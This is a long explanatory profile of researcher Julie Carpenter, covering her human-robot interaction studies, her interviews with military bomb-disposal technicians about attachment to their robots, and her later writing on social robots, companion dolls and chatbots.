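# Julie Carpenter: Her Career, Research and Public Views on Human Attachment to Robots and AI

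## Who is Julie Carpenter, and how did she come to study people and robots?

Julie Carpenter is an American social scientist who studies how people relate to robots and to artificial intelligence (AI). She became known for interviewing US military bomb-disposal technicians about the robots they used, research that became her doctoral dissertation in 2013 and a book in 2016. Reporters covered the research immediately, and the press list Carpenter keeps on her website has more than thirty items from September 2013 alone, many with headlines about soldiers' feelings for their machines. The list continues to 2026, and in its most recent years journalists ask her about chatbots more often than about soldiers. Her second book, *The Naked Android*, came out in 2024.

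Carpenter's field is human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people use, understand and respond to robots. It draws on several disciplines. The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) is for students of robotics, AI, psychology, sociology and design, and covers speech, nonverbal communication, emotion and ethics as well as the basics of how robots work. Carpenter came to the field from communication and design.

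Carpenter's work repeatedly uses the terms "emotional attachment" and "anthropomorphism". Emotional attachment is a bond that someone feels with a person or thing, shown, for example, by caring for it and feeling a sense of loss when it is gone. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as gender, personality or intention, to something that is not human. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A driver may call a car "she" and sell it without regret, and someone else may treasure a grandfather's watch without thinking it has a mind.

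### From film theory to the learning sciences

Carpenter's *CV/Résumé (highlights)* lists four degrees, none of them in robotics or computer science. She earned a bachelor's degree in communication arts from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999, concentrating on the theory of film, radio and television. She then earned two master's degrees, one in technical communication from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2004, concentrating on human-computer interaction, and one in technical communication and human-centered design from the University of Washington in 2007. She stayed at Washington for a doctorate in the learning sciences, the study of how people learn, which she completed at the College of Education in 2013.

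Her publications appear under two names. The earliest, under J. Hillan, include two short journal pieces from 2003, one on an online community for ill and disabled children and the other on doctors' use of web logs, and a 2005 conference paper arguing that developing socially intelligent machines required many disciplines.

Carpenter's 2009 theoretical paper *Why Send the Terminator To Do R2D2's Job?* shows the influence of this training most plainly. It starts from the work of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who held that people's dealings with computers and new media are fundamentally social and follow the same rules as their dealings with one another. She argues that if people respond socially to media without meaning to, and if a robot is a new medium, then people will also bring their own culture's norms and preferences to the robot. Designers therefore have to ask what users already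 believe about robots, and what background and assumptions they themselves bring to the job.

Carpenter drew on design research to explain how objects come to matter to their owners. The design theorist Donald Norman distinguished a quick "visceral" judgment of whether a thing is good or bad, a "behavioral" level concerned with how well it works in use, and a "reflective" level involving the owner's self-image and memories. He held that lasting emotional connections to products grow over time out of memory and association, which could explain how people become attached to a machine even if it has no face. Carpenter also used the idea of an affordance, a feature that suggests to people what a thing can do. Users who see eyes on a robot expect it to see, and perhaps to recognize them. People become less engaged when a robot's appearance and behavior don't match. In her earlier studies, people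 who watched video of a childlike robot asking a human for hugs at the wrong moment called it "insincere" or "fake".

The paper reports no new experiment and takes its main premise from other researchers. Carpenter had already helped to test that premise before writing the paper.

### Early experiments

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their robots are long out of date, the samples were small, and nearly all the participants were university students. But the studies show what questions she was asking before she met any soldiers.

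As a master's student at Washington, Carpenter worked with Christoph Bartneck of Eindhoven University of Technology and Juliane Reichenbach of the Technische Universität Berlin to study whether people reward and punish a robot teammate as they would a human one. *The carrot and the stick* (Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter, 2008) describes two experiments. In the first, twelve graduate students believed they were playing in a tournament linking three cities. Each player and a partner named or counted objects in pictures, and the player could then give the partner plus points for a right answer or minus points for a wrong one. The partner made errors 20% or 40% of the time. The partner's supposed identity changed from round to round. It could be a person, a computer, or one of three robots that players saw only in a photograph. The robots were a very lifelike android, a more mechanical humanoid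 called Tron-X, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

The differences in praise and punishment across the five partners were not statistically significant. Some pairwise comparisons suggested leniency toward the android and the dog, and some players said they found AIBO "very cute" and did not want to punish it. But the p-values for these comparisons were between .02 and .054, and five partners make ten possible pairs on every measure, so a few results of that size would turn up by chance. The paper also cites the similar treatment of the person and the computer as support for Reeves and Nass, but with twelve players, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. Only one player believed he had played with a real robot.

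The team used an actual AIBO in the second experiment. Its results had first appeared in a conference paper, *Well done, Robot!* (Reichenbach, Bartneck and Carpenter, 2006). Twenty-five students, mostly of industrial design and computer science, played one round with a person and one with the AIBO. Twelve sat back to back with their partner in the same room, while the other thirteen played with the partner out of sight.

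This time, players praised AIBO more often than they praised the human partner (p = .014), but punished the two equally. They were also more satisfied with the dog's performance, although it made errors at the same rate as the person. They seem not to have noticed their own favoritism, since they underestimated how much they had praised AIBO relative to the person. The researchers' explanation was that players had expected little of a robot dog and were pleasantly surprised. Whether AIBO was in the room made no difference.

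Sixteen of the 25 thought that AIBO could do the task, which was technically impossible at the time, but only five believed that they had actually played with it. This limits what the study can show, because the players may have been generous to the idea of a robot dog rather than to the robot. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that researchers might need to have people interact with the robot directly. Carpenter's dissertation met that condition outside the laboratory, since the people she interviewed worked with robots as part of their job.

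Her other early line of research concerned gender. In *Gender Representation and Humanoid Robots Designed for Domestic Use* (2009), Carpenter, Davis, Erwin-Stewart and three other co-authors explored what people expect of a humanoid robot in the home. *Gender and Robots* (Widder, 2022) summarizes the design. Ten women and nine men, all university students, watched videos of two robots, both introduced as a friend or member of the family. One looked female, with skin and hair; the other had arms and something like eyes but was distinctly mechanical. The students rated how human and how friendly each robot seemed, and how comfortable they would be with it at home. Only the ratings of how human the robots seemed gave a significant result.

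The interviews afterwards were more interesting. Participants kept bringing up the female-looking robot's gender, although the rating form hadn't asked about it, and said they felt more comfortable with the robot because it was female, pretty and comforting. They would mostly let either robot do menial chores. They were less happy for a robot to answer the phone or look after children, and least happy for it to touch people affectionately. Widder faults the paper for not comparing the answers of women and men. The design also cannot separate the effect of gender from that of human likeness, because the female-looking robot was the more humanlike one.

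Later research supports the hunch that gender matters, though not all the findings agree. Widder concluded from 46 studies published up to 2018 that people assume robots are male by default and apply human gender stereotypes to them, and that men tend to engage with robots more than women do. In one of the larger experiments, 163 people preferred a female-presenting robot for healthcare and a male-presenting one for security. But a survey of 379 owners of the Roomba robot vacuum found them as likely to give it a female name as a male one, which is hard to reconcile with a male default. Owners who ascribed a gender to their Roomba were also more satisfied with it. In *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots*, Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues (2022) again found that people apply gender-role stereotypes to humanoid robots. Grassini, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The Influence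 of Gendered Physical Attributes and Personality Traits on Robot Perception*, examine how a robot's gender cues affect which roles people think suit it.

### The Cal Poly fellowship and applied work

Since 2015 Carpenter has been an external fellow of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), which studies the risks and the ethical and social effects of new technologies. The philosopher Patrick Lin directs the group, and his grants give an idea of its range. His Cal Poly profile, *Patrick Lin*, lists grants covering autonomous vehicles, predictive policing, cybersecurity in outer space, robot cooks and, from 2024 to 2026, a risk assessment of military AI for the US Department of Defense.

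Carpenter lists her Cal Poly post under "Volunteer Research Experience". It is not a faculty job, though news reports that introduce her as a Cal Poly researcher can give that impression. Her duties include assessing ethical and social concerns, publishing, and talking to policymakers, businesses and the public. As part of this work, she wrote a 2020 book chapter on road rage in an age of AI-driven cars, with funding through the group and the National Science Foundation.

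She has also worked in industry. A speaker profile from the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival, *Julie Carpenter*, describes her as a research scientist in the Digital Experiences Lab of the consulting firm Accenture in San Francisco. The profile mentions the prizes that her best-known applied project won in June 2019, so it was written after that.

That project was Q, a synthetic voice designed so that listeners could not tell whether it was male or female. At the time, Siri, Alexa and Google's home assistant all had feminine voices by default, and the makers of Q wanted to show that this was a choice with social consequences. The idea came from Virtue, a Copenhagen advertising agency owned by the media company VICE. According to the agency's awards entry on Love the Work (2019), its staff had the idea in July 2018, brought in a linguist that month, and added Carpenter as a consultant in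 October, shortly before the recordings. The production budget was $3,000. Carpenter writes in *Project Q* that she used research on people and technology to advise the team, and presented the project to the press, museums and the Cannes jury.

Sound engineers recorded several speakers, altered the recordings with software, and tested successive versions on more than 4,600 people. The voice they chose lies between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that listeners tend to hear as gender-neutral. Accounts differ on the speakers. Carpenter counts six, male, female, transgender and nonbinary; Love the Work reports two dozen, all transgender or nonbinary; and Dezeen's *Q is the world's first gender-neutral voice technology* reports five.

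More importantly, the agency and Carpenter report different results. The agency says a majority of the testers heard the voice as neutral. Carpenter says half did, and the other half split evenly between male and female. If a voice has no strong gender cues, listeners who chose a gender should split roughly evenly, so the engineering worked by her figures. But she also writes that the people surveyed were between 25 and 40 and defined themselves as nonbinary. Their answers therefore can't show how the general public would hear Q.

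Q won the Glass Lion for Change and three bronze Lions at the Cannes advertising festival in 2019, and a UNESCO publication on gender and digital skills cited it as an example of innovation. Carpenter told Marketing-Interactive that Q "forces a critical examination of these belief systems", meaning cultural biases about who sounds trustworthy or intelligent. The agency had hoped that the large technology companies would offer Q as a third voice option, and in 2019 it reported talks with one of them. In a later account, Carpenter calls the project a proof of concept and mentions no company that adopted the voice.

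Carpenter returned to military questions in 2022 and 2023, when she advised an Australian defense project on human-machine teams. According to Carpenter, the researchers, led by Zena Assad, were developing safety requirements for these teams that would not restrict the people who deploy them. This role is also listed under her volunteer research.

Her talks follow the same path, from soldiers to designers to chatbot users. At a 2014 training forum in Arlington, Virginia, on countering improvised bombs, she spoke about how attachment to a robot might affect an operator's decisions. At UX Week in San Francisco in August 2018, she spoke to designers about "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer users against their own interests. That talk marks a shift of emphasis from Carpenter's 2009 paper, in which a good designer of social robots encouraged users to believe in the machine's sophistication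 "so they do not expect errors". A critic of dark patterns might well want to qualify that advice. In February 2025 she joined a panel on AI and love for Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, and that November she joined one on the ethics of autonomous weapons at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California.

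## What did she find when she interviewed bomb-disposal technicians?

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the military specialty of finding and disarming bombs and other explosives. American EOD technicians deal with everything from old shells to nuclear weapons, but in Iraq and Afghanistan their main concern was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb that insurgents often hid beside a road. According to Brookings' *Robots at War*, insurgents in Iraq were carrying out about 2,500 IED attacks a month by 2006, and a typical EOD team answered more than 600 calls in one tour.

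The teams steered their robots from a distance. A common model, the TALON, is a low machine on tank-like tracks that looks like neither a person nor an animal. Its operator watches the camera feed and drives the robot up to the suspected bomb to inspect it, pull it apart or place a charge beside it. If the robot can't do the job, the team leader usually has to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the device, so everyone on the team has a practical reason to care about the robot.

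Journalists had already reported that technicians grew fond of their robots, but the research was less clear. Carpenter's doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), cites a survey of 746 soldiers by a researcher named Kolb, who could not show that soldiers became emotionally attached to robots. Carpenter interviewed a small number of people at length, asking what shaped their everyday dealings with the robots.

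### The interviews

Carpenter recruited participants between March and August 2011 through social media, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and coffee shops. The most successful method was snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. She paid each participant $35. Her notices asked for anyone who had worked with robots in a military field setting, but her first contact came from the local EOD community, and everyone she interviewed worked in EOD, wherever they were based.

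Carpenter interviewed 23 technicians, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps, and they averaged 13 years of service. Each filled out a short background questionnaire and then spoke with her for about 40 minutes, nine in person and 14 over Skype. She asked twelve standard questions, starting with the person's job and ending with "what is a robot?", and added follow-up questions as she went.

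Carpenter analyzed the transcripts using thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages with codes, group the codes into categories, and look for themes that run through many interviews. She and a fellow doctoral student coded the transcripts separately, starting from a list of 38 codes, then compared notes and refined the list over three rounds. Two serving EOD members also checked the findings. One read his own remark that "you always have problems" with robots and asked her to soften it to "can always".

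These checks reduce the risk that one researcher misread the interviews, but they can't correct problems with the sample. Snowball sampling tends to bring in people who know one another and may think alike. Carpenter also gives few counts, reporting only that "some" technicians named their robots and "several" dismissed the idea of attachment. She acknowledges that the sample was too small to compare the service branches and that the results may not hold for EOD personnel in general. The recruiting notices, however, mentioned teamwork and training rather than feelings, so they probably didn't attract people who were unusually fond of robots.

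### Teammates and tools

Participants kept bringing up what makes a good EOD team, though Carpenter had not asked about it. She sorted their comments into beliefs, values and strategies, and called the result the Human-Human Interaction Model (HHIM).

Technicians believed their work was unusual and very hard, and took pride in being able to do it. Roy, an Air Force sergeant (all the names are pseudonyms), recalled that three of the 30 people who started training with him graduated. What they valued most was one another. Simon, a Marine, said that anyone wearing an EOD patch was family, if "kind of dysfunctional". To get through the work, they put fear aside until the job was over, rehearsed what might go wrong, and talked constantly. Jed, a senior Navy technician, said that when a team came back from a call, the others would ask whether it could have done anything differently, and the jokes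 would start once everyone understood what had happened. These discussions matter because EOD team leaders, unlike many others in the military, often ask junior members for their views before deciding what to do.

The technicians seldom described robots in these terms. Carpenter found instead that they relied on their robots but distrusted them, and insisted that the robots were tools but often treated them as something more. She called this the Robot Accommodation Dilemma (RAD).

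The technicians' distrust came from experience with robots that lost radio contact, ran out of battery and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing the signal for two or three seconds and no longer knowing where the robot was or how it was positioned. Aaron, also in the Army, said that if his team felt anything toward the robot, it was "anger and frustration". Yet they all wanted to send a robot rather than a person whenever possible. Rashad, another soldier, said they used robots because "they're expendable".

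In Carpenter's questionnaire, every participant defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical. But many also gave robots names, called them "he" or "she", and spoke of them in ways they never spoke of their other equipment during the interviews.

"Dilemma" fits the first of these conflicts better than the second. It is hard to decide how far to trust an unreliable machine that may save your life, and a wrong decision can kill someone. Calling a machine "she" while knowing that it's a machine needn't trouble anyone, and most of the technicians did it as a joke. Carpenter describes them as playful and self-aware about it. She shows that people can hold both attitudes at once, but not that they suffer from doing so.

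### Three forms of attachment

Carpenter distinguishes three ways in which technicians spoke of being attached to a robot.

Some technicians saw the robot as an extension of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called his robot "an extension of my hands", and Simon said he could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked. Jed's ideal robot would be "a full human avatar", with all his abilities but without his body's limits.

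Others treated the robot as a mascot or an animal. Wade, a National Guard sergeant, called his Fido. He kept it clean and charged, and said he looked after it as well as he did his teammates. He also had a selfish reason to do so, because if anything happened to the robot, he would have to approach the bomb himself.

Finally, some spoke of the robot as if it were a person. Connor's team spent most nights in their truck with a TALON lying in the center aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle "so he'd have a woman to cuddle with". Connor said the naming was a way to be funny and keep up morale. The team chose their robots' names by vote. When a bomb destroyed Danielle, they got another robot. "Danielle" is a pseudonym because, as Carpenter explained to Holland Michel in *The Professor of Robot Love*, so many EOD technicians know one another that a robot's real name could have identified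 its operator.

The first form may depend partly on how the robots looked. Carpenter cites an experiment by Groom and colleagues suggesting that people more readily extend their sense of self into robots that look less human. If so, her findings about tracked machines may be a poor guide to how soldiers would feel about humanoid ones.

Brady, an Army sergeant, had mixed attitudes toward his robot. His team called their TALON Elly. He would coax her along as he worked ("C'mon honey") and wash her down after a mission, and he described her as almost part of the family. When Carpenter asked whether danger to the robot had ever affected his decisions, he replied, "Yes and no." He would always risk the robot before a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular robot, because the team had spares. But every robot had its quirks, and if he lost one he had worked with for four months, he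 would "have to learn a whole new robot".

Brady had a practical reason to protect Elly, since she was the robot he knew how to drive, so the "yes" in that answer doesn't necessarily show affection. A researcher who saw him hesitate to risk her could not have told from that alone whether he was fond of her or just didn't want to start again with unfamiliar controls.

Jed's account of losing a robot is more emotional. He was angry that someone had blown it up, partly because he was now "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck himself. He felt a little melancholy about a machine that had "given its life" to save him. Then he called it just a tool and said he was generally happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, before ending with "Poor little fella."

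### Does attachment change decisions?

The university announced the research on September 17, 2013, in a press release titled *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. Armstrong (2013) quoted Carpenter as saying, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." But Armstrong also reported that the soldiers had told Carpenter that the chance of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger.

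The soldiers Carpenter interviewed said that attachment to their robots didn't affect their decisions. Carpenter's statement is an inference, and she words it much more cautiously in her dissertation, where she writes that attachment "may impact" decisions and recommends further research.

Her grounds for suspecting an effect came from other people's work. She cites research by Chandler and Schwarz suggesting that people are reluctant to replace possessions they think of as alive. She also cites an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues with Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. People who had spent ten minutes with Pleo showed more physiological arousal when they later watched videos of it than people who had not. This difference appeared both when the video showed someone torturing the robot and when it showed nothing bad happening to it, so distress at the robot's suffering can't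 fully explain it. Neither study involved a trained operator deciding whether to risk a robot to protect a colleague.

The soldiers' denial is not strong evidence either. Carpenter could not watch them on missions, so she had only their word for what they did. People often misjudge their own bias, and in her earlier experiment with the robot dog AIBO, players underestimated how much they favored it with praise. A technician might also not want to tell a stranger that he had put a machine before the mission. The question about danger to the robot was a follow-up, not one of the twelve standard questions, and the dissertation doesn't give the number of people who answered it.

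The question itself is also a problem, because Brady answered it by comparing the robot with a human being, and in that comparison even a very fond operator would sacrifice the robot. Attachment is more likely to matter in closer decisions, such as which of two robots to send, or whether to risk a familiar robot for a slightly better look at a device. A researcher could test this by giving operators a choice between equally capable robots, one familiar and one new, and varying how much practice they had with each. That would separate affection from the convenience of knowing the controls.

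Some later work treats closeness to robots as a goal. The University of South Australia (2019) described research by Mark Billinghurst, one of its professors, with James Wen and others at the US Air Force Academy. They concluded that people must accept robots as teammates before a mixed team can work fully as one. If they are right, armed forces that want good teamwork may have to accept some reluctance to lose robots, although evidence that people accept a robot as a teammate doesn't establish that they are unwilling to lose it.

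### How the robot funerals entered the story

The dissertation describes no robot funeral, although many people know this research as the study that found soldiers holding them. The nearest thing is a story from Ben, an Air Force sergeant, about a friend whose robot had been blown up. The day after the team brought back the pieces, a sign appeared with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Ben told the story as an example of the "inevitable kidding around".

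The claim about funerals first appeared in the press release, in which Armstrong quoted Carpenter saying that soldiers would call a lost robot a "poor little guy" or "they'd say they had a funeral for it". One of the 23 technicians may well have told her this in an unpublished part of an interview. But she gave no number, place or description in the quote, and didn't make clear whether the funeral was serious or another joke.

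The next day, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented the claim in its headline as Carpenter's conclusion and left out the soldiers' denial. Schroeder reported in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* that the story set off discussions on Reddit. A user there called "mastersterling" wrote that soldiers he had worked with gave a destroyed robot a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji, a base in Iraq. PBS updated its story to include the salute, correctly crediting Reddit.

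Other outlets were less careful. Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals* (2013) attributed the funerals to the study, although it did mention that the soldiers denied any effect on their decisions. The Christian Science Monitor opened its report with medals and 21-gun salutes before turning to the 23 interviews. A passage quoted in Afflictor's *Soldiers Are Developing Some Unorthodox Relationships With Their Machines* listed the salutes and medals among anecdotes from Carpenter's interviews. In the introduction to his interview with her, Holland Michel wrote that the study had shown soldiers even falling in love with their robots. In her own answers, Carpenter called the technicians' reactions "very normal" and saw nothing troubling in Connor's story about Danielle.

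In University of Washington Magazine, Carpenter described a soldier who had worked with his robot for a long time and, when it was blown up, put a sign on it that said "why me?" If this is Ben's story, the sign also changed in the retelling, from a joke about the operator to the operator's own gesture of grief. The magazine did credit the burial at Taji to Reddit rather than to her research.

González (2022), in a book extract, gives a fuller account of the burial, with soldiers and Marines in 114-degree heat around the open grave of a robot called Boomer while a bugler plays "Taps". He says the robot received its medals in 2013. That date is hard to accept, since American combat forces had left Iraq at the end of 2011; 2013 is the year of the Reddit comment. The ceremony may have taken place, perhaps some years earlier, but it wasn't among the findings of Carpenter's study, and it can't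 show how common such ceremonies were.

### The 2016 book and the question of autonomy

Carpenter turned the dissertation into a book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces: A War Story*, published in 2016. That February, Patrick Lin of Cal Poly interviewed her about the book and her main findings in *Relationships with Robots* (Lin, 2016). She put more emphasis than the early headlines had on the robot as an extension of the operator, which she now called a form of attachment in its own right. She said some technicians had blamed themselves when a robot failed, even when the fault was purely mechanical.

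This makes the main concern that soldiers will take a robot's failures personally, rather than that they will love their robots too much. Taking those failures personally can cause stress even in soldiers who don't think of the robot as a pet or a friend. The interviews also support this concern better than the idea that a technician would put a robot before a mission.

Carpenter was more tentative than she had been in 2013 about how attachment might affect operators' decisions. She asked when feelings for a robot might distract an operator "even for a split second", and whether losing a robot would be more like denting a cherished car or losing a pet. She also raised the opposite possibility, that people who work through humanlike robots from far away might become indifferent to using them.

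The dissertation assumed such robots were coming. It cited a 2004 poll in which US military officers expected humanoid robot infantry by 2025. That forecast was wrong, but military robots have raised another question from Carpenter's 2013 list for future research, which is how responsible operators will feel as machines do more on their own. In November 2025, she joined a Markkula Center panel on autonomous weapons, "Code, Command, and Consequences". Raicu's *Ethics in The Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists the other panelists as Lieutenant Colonel David von Bargen and Tim Henderson.

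Omar, one of the technicians in the dissertation, told engineers that he liked some of his robots' autonomous functions but wanted none of them to start without an order from the operator. Even if the robot tipped over, he didn't want it to right itself until he told it to.

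## How does she explain attachment to robots and chatbots?

The bomb-disposal technicians grew attached to machines that had no face and never spoke. In her second book, *The Naked Android* (Carpenter, 2024), Carpenter widened the question to robots in general, including those that companies build to be sociable. The book came out on November 13, 2024, but some people date it to 2025, its copyright year.

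Carpenter argues that robots and the stories about them shape each other. People learn what a robot is from stories in films, religion and publicity. The resulting expectations guide what engineers build and how people treat it. The finished robots then change what people imagine robots to be and provide material for new stories.

The robot funerals are a good example of how news coverage shapes expectations, although Carpenter doesn't present them as one. After a Reddit comment became news, the coverage led readers to expect soldiers to mourn their robots. In October 2025 the philosopher Jennifer Jill Fellows, who had read Carpenter's first book, brought up the funerals in an interview for the podcast Cyborg Goddess (*Transcripts for Season 4 Episode 6*). Carpenter replied that technicians whose service she could verify had told her they would never bury a robot, because the equipment is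 too sensitive to leave behind. As a less dramatic sign of attachment, she said someone at a robot factory had told her that broken robots sometimes arrived with letters giving the robot's name and asking for the same one back.

### What the designers told her

Carpenter based the book partly on long interviews, which it prints in full. She spoke to Takeshi Koshiishi, who designed Honda's walking humanoid Asimo, and to Hiroshi Ishiguro, a Japanese roboticist who builds very lifelike androids, including a copy of himself. Ishiguro told her that everyone said the copy closely resembled him, but he disagreed. He said this made him realize how little he knew about his own appearance, voice and movements. Nadia Magnenat Thalmann, who works in Switzerland, also has a robot double, and both she and Ishiguro have noticed that they are aging while their robots stay the same.

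Carpenter compares such robots to funhouse mirrors. Designers decide what to copy, so the robot reflects who people think they are or would like to be.

According to Carpenter, almost all the designers mentioned science fiction as an inspiration. This only weakly supports her claim that stories influence design, because a designer may mention a film to make a decision easier to explain. The designers she discussed with Fellows also build humanlike robots, so they are the most likely to have taken ideas from fiction. People who design warehouse robots would be a harder test of her claim. Asimo also had a practical purpose, since Honda wanted to help older people in Japan live independently at home. Carpenter's theory can help explain why the helper had to look like a person, which that purpose doesn't explain. Asimo never did this work and served mainly as a traveling ambassador for Honda.

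### The human gaze

Carpenter uses the term "human gaze" for the "cultural filters that we use when building and interacting with AI". These filters affect what people regard as human or artificial, and which problems they think robots should solve. She gives the example of Tesla's demonstrations of its Optimus robot mixing drinks. She doubts that many people would pay tens of thousands of dollars for a bartender at home, and thinks Tesla chose the scene to impress a particular audience.

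The term comes from film theory, her undergraduate subject. The critic Laura Mulvey argued that films, mostly made by men, present women for a male viewer to look at. Carpenter also drew on Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote about how being seen by another person makes people conscious of themselves, and on Jacques Derrida, who wrote about feeling embarrassed to stand naked in front of his cat, even though he knew the cat didn't care. Derrida's story helped give the book its title. The technicians Carpenter studied showed a similar conflict when they called a robot a mere tool and then coaxed it along. She had named this conflict the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

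The comparison with Mulvey has a limit. The women in a film stand for real women, who can suffer from the way films show them. Looking at a robot doesn't harm the robot, so any harm the human gaze does must be to people.

Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot with a woman's face and makeup, shows how this could happen. Carpenter says that male roboticists model their female robots on wives, girlfriends, film stars and, in one case, a newscaster, but never on an older woman they don't find attractive. Sophia has appeared on talk shows, where it seemed to hold conversations. According to Carpenter, the robot was either reciting a script or relaying answers from someone offstage, but many viewers believed it was intelligent. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship. Carpenter thinks the government wanted to improve its reputation and the company wanted publicity, and she points out that honoring a robot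 shaped like a woman does nothing about the country's human rights record. The episode fits her theory because a staged performance raised people's expectations, which then fed a public debate about legal rights for robots.

Her chapter on religion is about differences between cultures. She describes a small Catholic robot, developed by Gabriele Trovato, that says prayers with people who come to it for comfort. Ishiguro told her that the Japanese think of the soul differently. She takes him to mean that everything has a purpose, so how people care for the things around them reflects on them. She says Americans more often see new technology as a problem or as something forced on them.

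This is weak evidence for a difference between two countries. Testing for one would require people from both countries to meet the same robot under the same conditions. The concept is also very broad. Carpenter says the gaze changes with context, so a warm response to a robot and a hostile one can both count as examples of it. She makes the modest claim that the idea gives people a name for their assumptions and helps designers look for blind spots. It works well for those purposes, but it predicts little about what a given person will do.

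### How attachment grows

The subtitle of *The Naked Android* pairs the human gaze with "synthetic socialness", the social character that machines seem to have. According to the publisher's description, this character comes from designers, who build qualities such as understanding and desire into robots, and from the people who live with the robots and project these qualities onto them.

Carpenter put more weight on projection when she spoke to Fellows. She defined a social robot as any robot that somebody treats as social, because the socialness "lives in the people interacting with it". This definition covers the bomb-disposal robots, which nobody designed to be sociable, but it makes it harder to hold a manufacturer responsible for giving a product big eyes and a child's voice to win affection. For such products, the two-part account in the publisher's description is more useful.

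The armed forces had only two categories, personnel and equipment, and Carpenter thinks robots are coming to occupy a third. People often object that sailors name their boats and drivers name their cars. She replies that nobody invites a car to a meeting, but some technicians jokingly included the robot when they discussed how a mission had gone, pretending that it could act for itself.

Socialness differs from attachment, which Carpenter says takes time. A person can like someone, or even be attracted to them, at a first meeting without being attached. Attachment develops as the owner looks after the thing and builds a history with it. This would explain why robot operators, who maintained the machine and sometimes slept beside it, felt differently about it than the teammate who kept watch with binoculars did.

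At the start of the interview, the technicians defined a robot as a tool or a machine. When Carpenter asked again at the end, most went back and forth, saying that it was only a machine but that you do get attached to it. Carpenter thinks many of them were talking through their feelings for the first time. Another possibility is that 40 minutes of questions about robots encouraged them to feel more strongly about the subject than they had before.

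Carpenter's recent article in the journal *AI & Society* is also about time. On her website, she says it covers how attachment to conversational AI "develops through interaction over time" and what this means for trust, dependency and governance. If she is right, short laboratory sessions will miss most of this attachment. For example, a one-afternoon safety test could detect no attachment in someone who would be badly upset to lose the same chatbot six months later.

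### A doll that watches over its owner

Hyodol is a soft, wide-eyed doll for older people in South Korea. It uses ChatGPT to talk with its owner as a seven-year-old child would, and reminds them to eat and take medicine. It also keeps voice logs, tracks the owner's safety with sensors, and alerts caregivers if something seems wrong. Carpenter discussed the doll with Michelle Kim, who reported on it for Rest of World. On her website, Carpenter connects it with her book.

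A plain box on the wall could do the doll's monitoring, but the makers chose the form of a child. That choice draws on a story every owner already knows, about a grandchild who comes to visit, and some owners call the doll a grandchild. People who have never seen one of the dolls get the same story from the headline of Kim's article, in which the dolls charm their way into nursing.

Carpenter is concerned that the same doll both comforts and monitors its user. She asks how much control users or their caregivers have over the data, and how well they understand what they are giving up. Her theory suggests why a consent form can't easily fix this. People sign the form at the beginning, before they become attached to the doll. Someone who has grown fond of the doll will probably keep it close and talk to it more, which gives the caregivers better information and makes the doll harder to send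 back.

Carpenter argues that robots more often change relationships between people than end them. Kim's article describes the doll as a "first layer" of observation, with human care workers behind it. Beater (2019), in *Social care robots privatise loneliness*, is more pessimistic. She warns that lonely people may come to depend on automated smiles if society goes on devaluing social care. Their views differ on whether relatives and care workers will visit less often after the doll arrives. Carpenter's theory explains why the doll looks like a child but can't settle this question, which researchers could study by measuring visits.

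### Sex robots and the insincere kiss

Carpenter has also written three book chapters on intimacy and loneliness. The earliest, "Deus Sex Machina: Loving Robot Sex Workers, and the Allure of an Insincere Kiss", appeared in the 2017 collection *Robot Sex*. According to Farrell's *Not Just in Factories* (2021), Carpenter expected people to keep making sex robots more humanlike, with natural language, social behavior and displays of emotion, to strengthen the illusion of a human partner. One obstacle was the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot looks almost, but not quite, human.

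McClelland (2017), in *Confronting Emerging New Technology*, reviewed the collection harshly. He agreed with Carpenter that the uncanny valley was a serious obstacle, but complained that she cited little of the research on how to reduce it. He also objected to her describing future sex robots as "actors and sentient". He thought most of the contributors had fallen into an "imagination trap", in which film robots such as R2D2 led them to believe that real ones were about to arrive. Carpenter warns readers about this kind of influence in her later book.

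McClelland thought real intimacy with a machine would require human-level AI, which most experts then considered decades away, and an agile body that might cost millions of dollars. By early 2025, Carpenter was commenting in the New York Times on a woman in love with ChatGPT, which can converse but has no body. This case supports Carpenter's emphasis on what users project, and it suggests that both she and McClelland overestimated how much a robot's body would matter.

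According to Literary Hub's *When Loneliness Leads to Sex Robots*, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson began a campaign in 2015 to ban sex robots because they degrade women's bodies and can't teach anyone about boundaries and consent. Monti and co-authors (2026) raise a different objection that applies even to chatbots without bodies. Writing about the companion chatbot Replika, they argue that such products risk dehumanizing users by drawing out their emotion and attention while being unable to return anything. Carpenter already concedes that the affection isn't mutual with her phrase "an insincere kiss", but a user who knows this still spends real time and feeling on the machine. How harmful this is depends largely on what the user would otherwise have done with that time and feeling.

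### Robots as solace

In her essay for *The Love Makers* (Campbell, 2021), a novel published with essays by researchers, Carpenter argues that attachment to a robot can be a normal response and needn't be a symptom of loneliness or poor adjustment. She points out that people with friends can still be lonely if they aren't emotionally close to anyone, as is often the case for soldiers on deployment. For them a robot may be a blank slate onto which they can project what they need, perhaps even with some therapeutic benefit. Few will admit to such an attachment because they expect ridicule.

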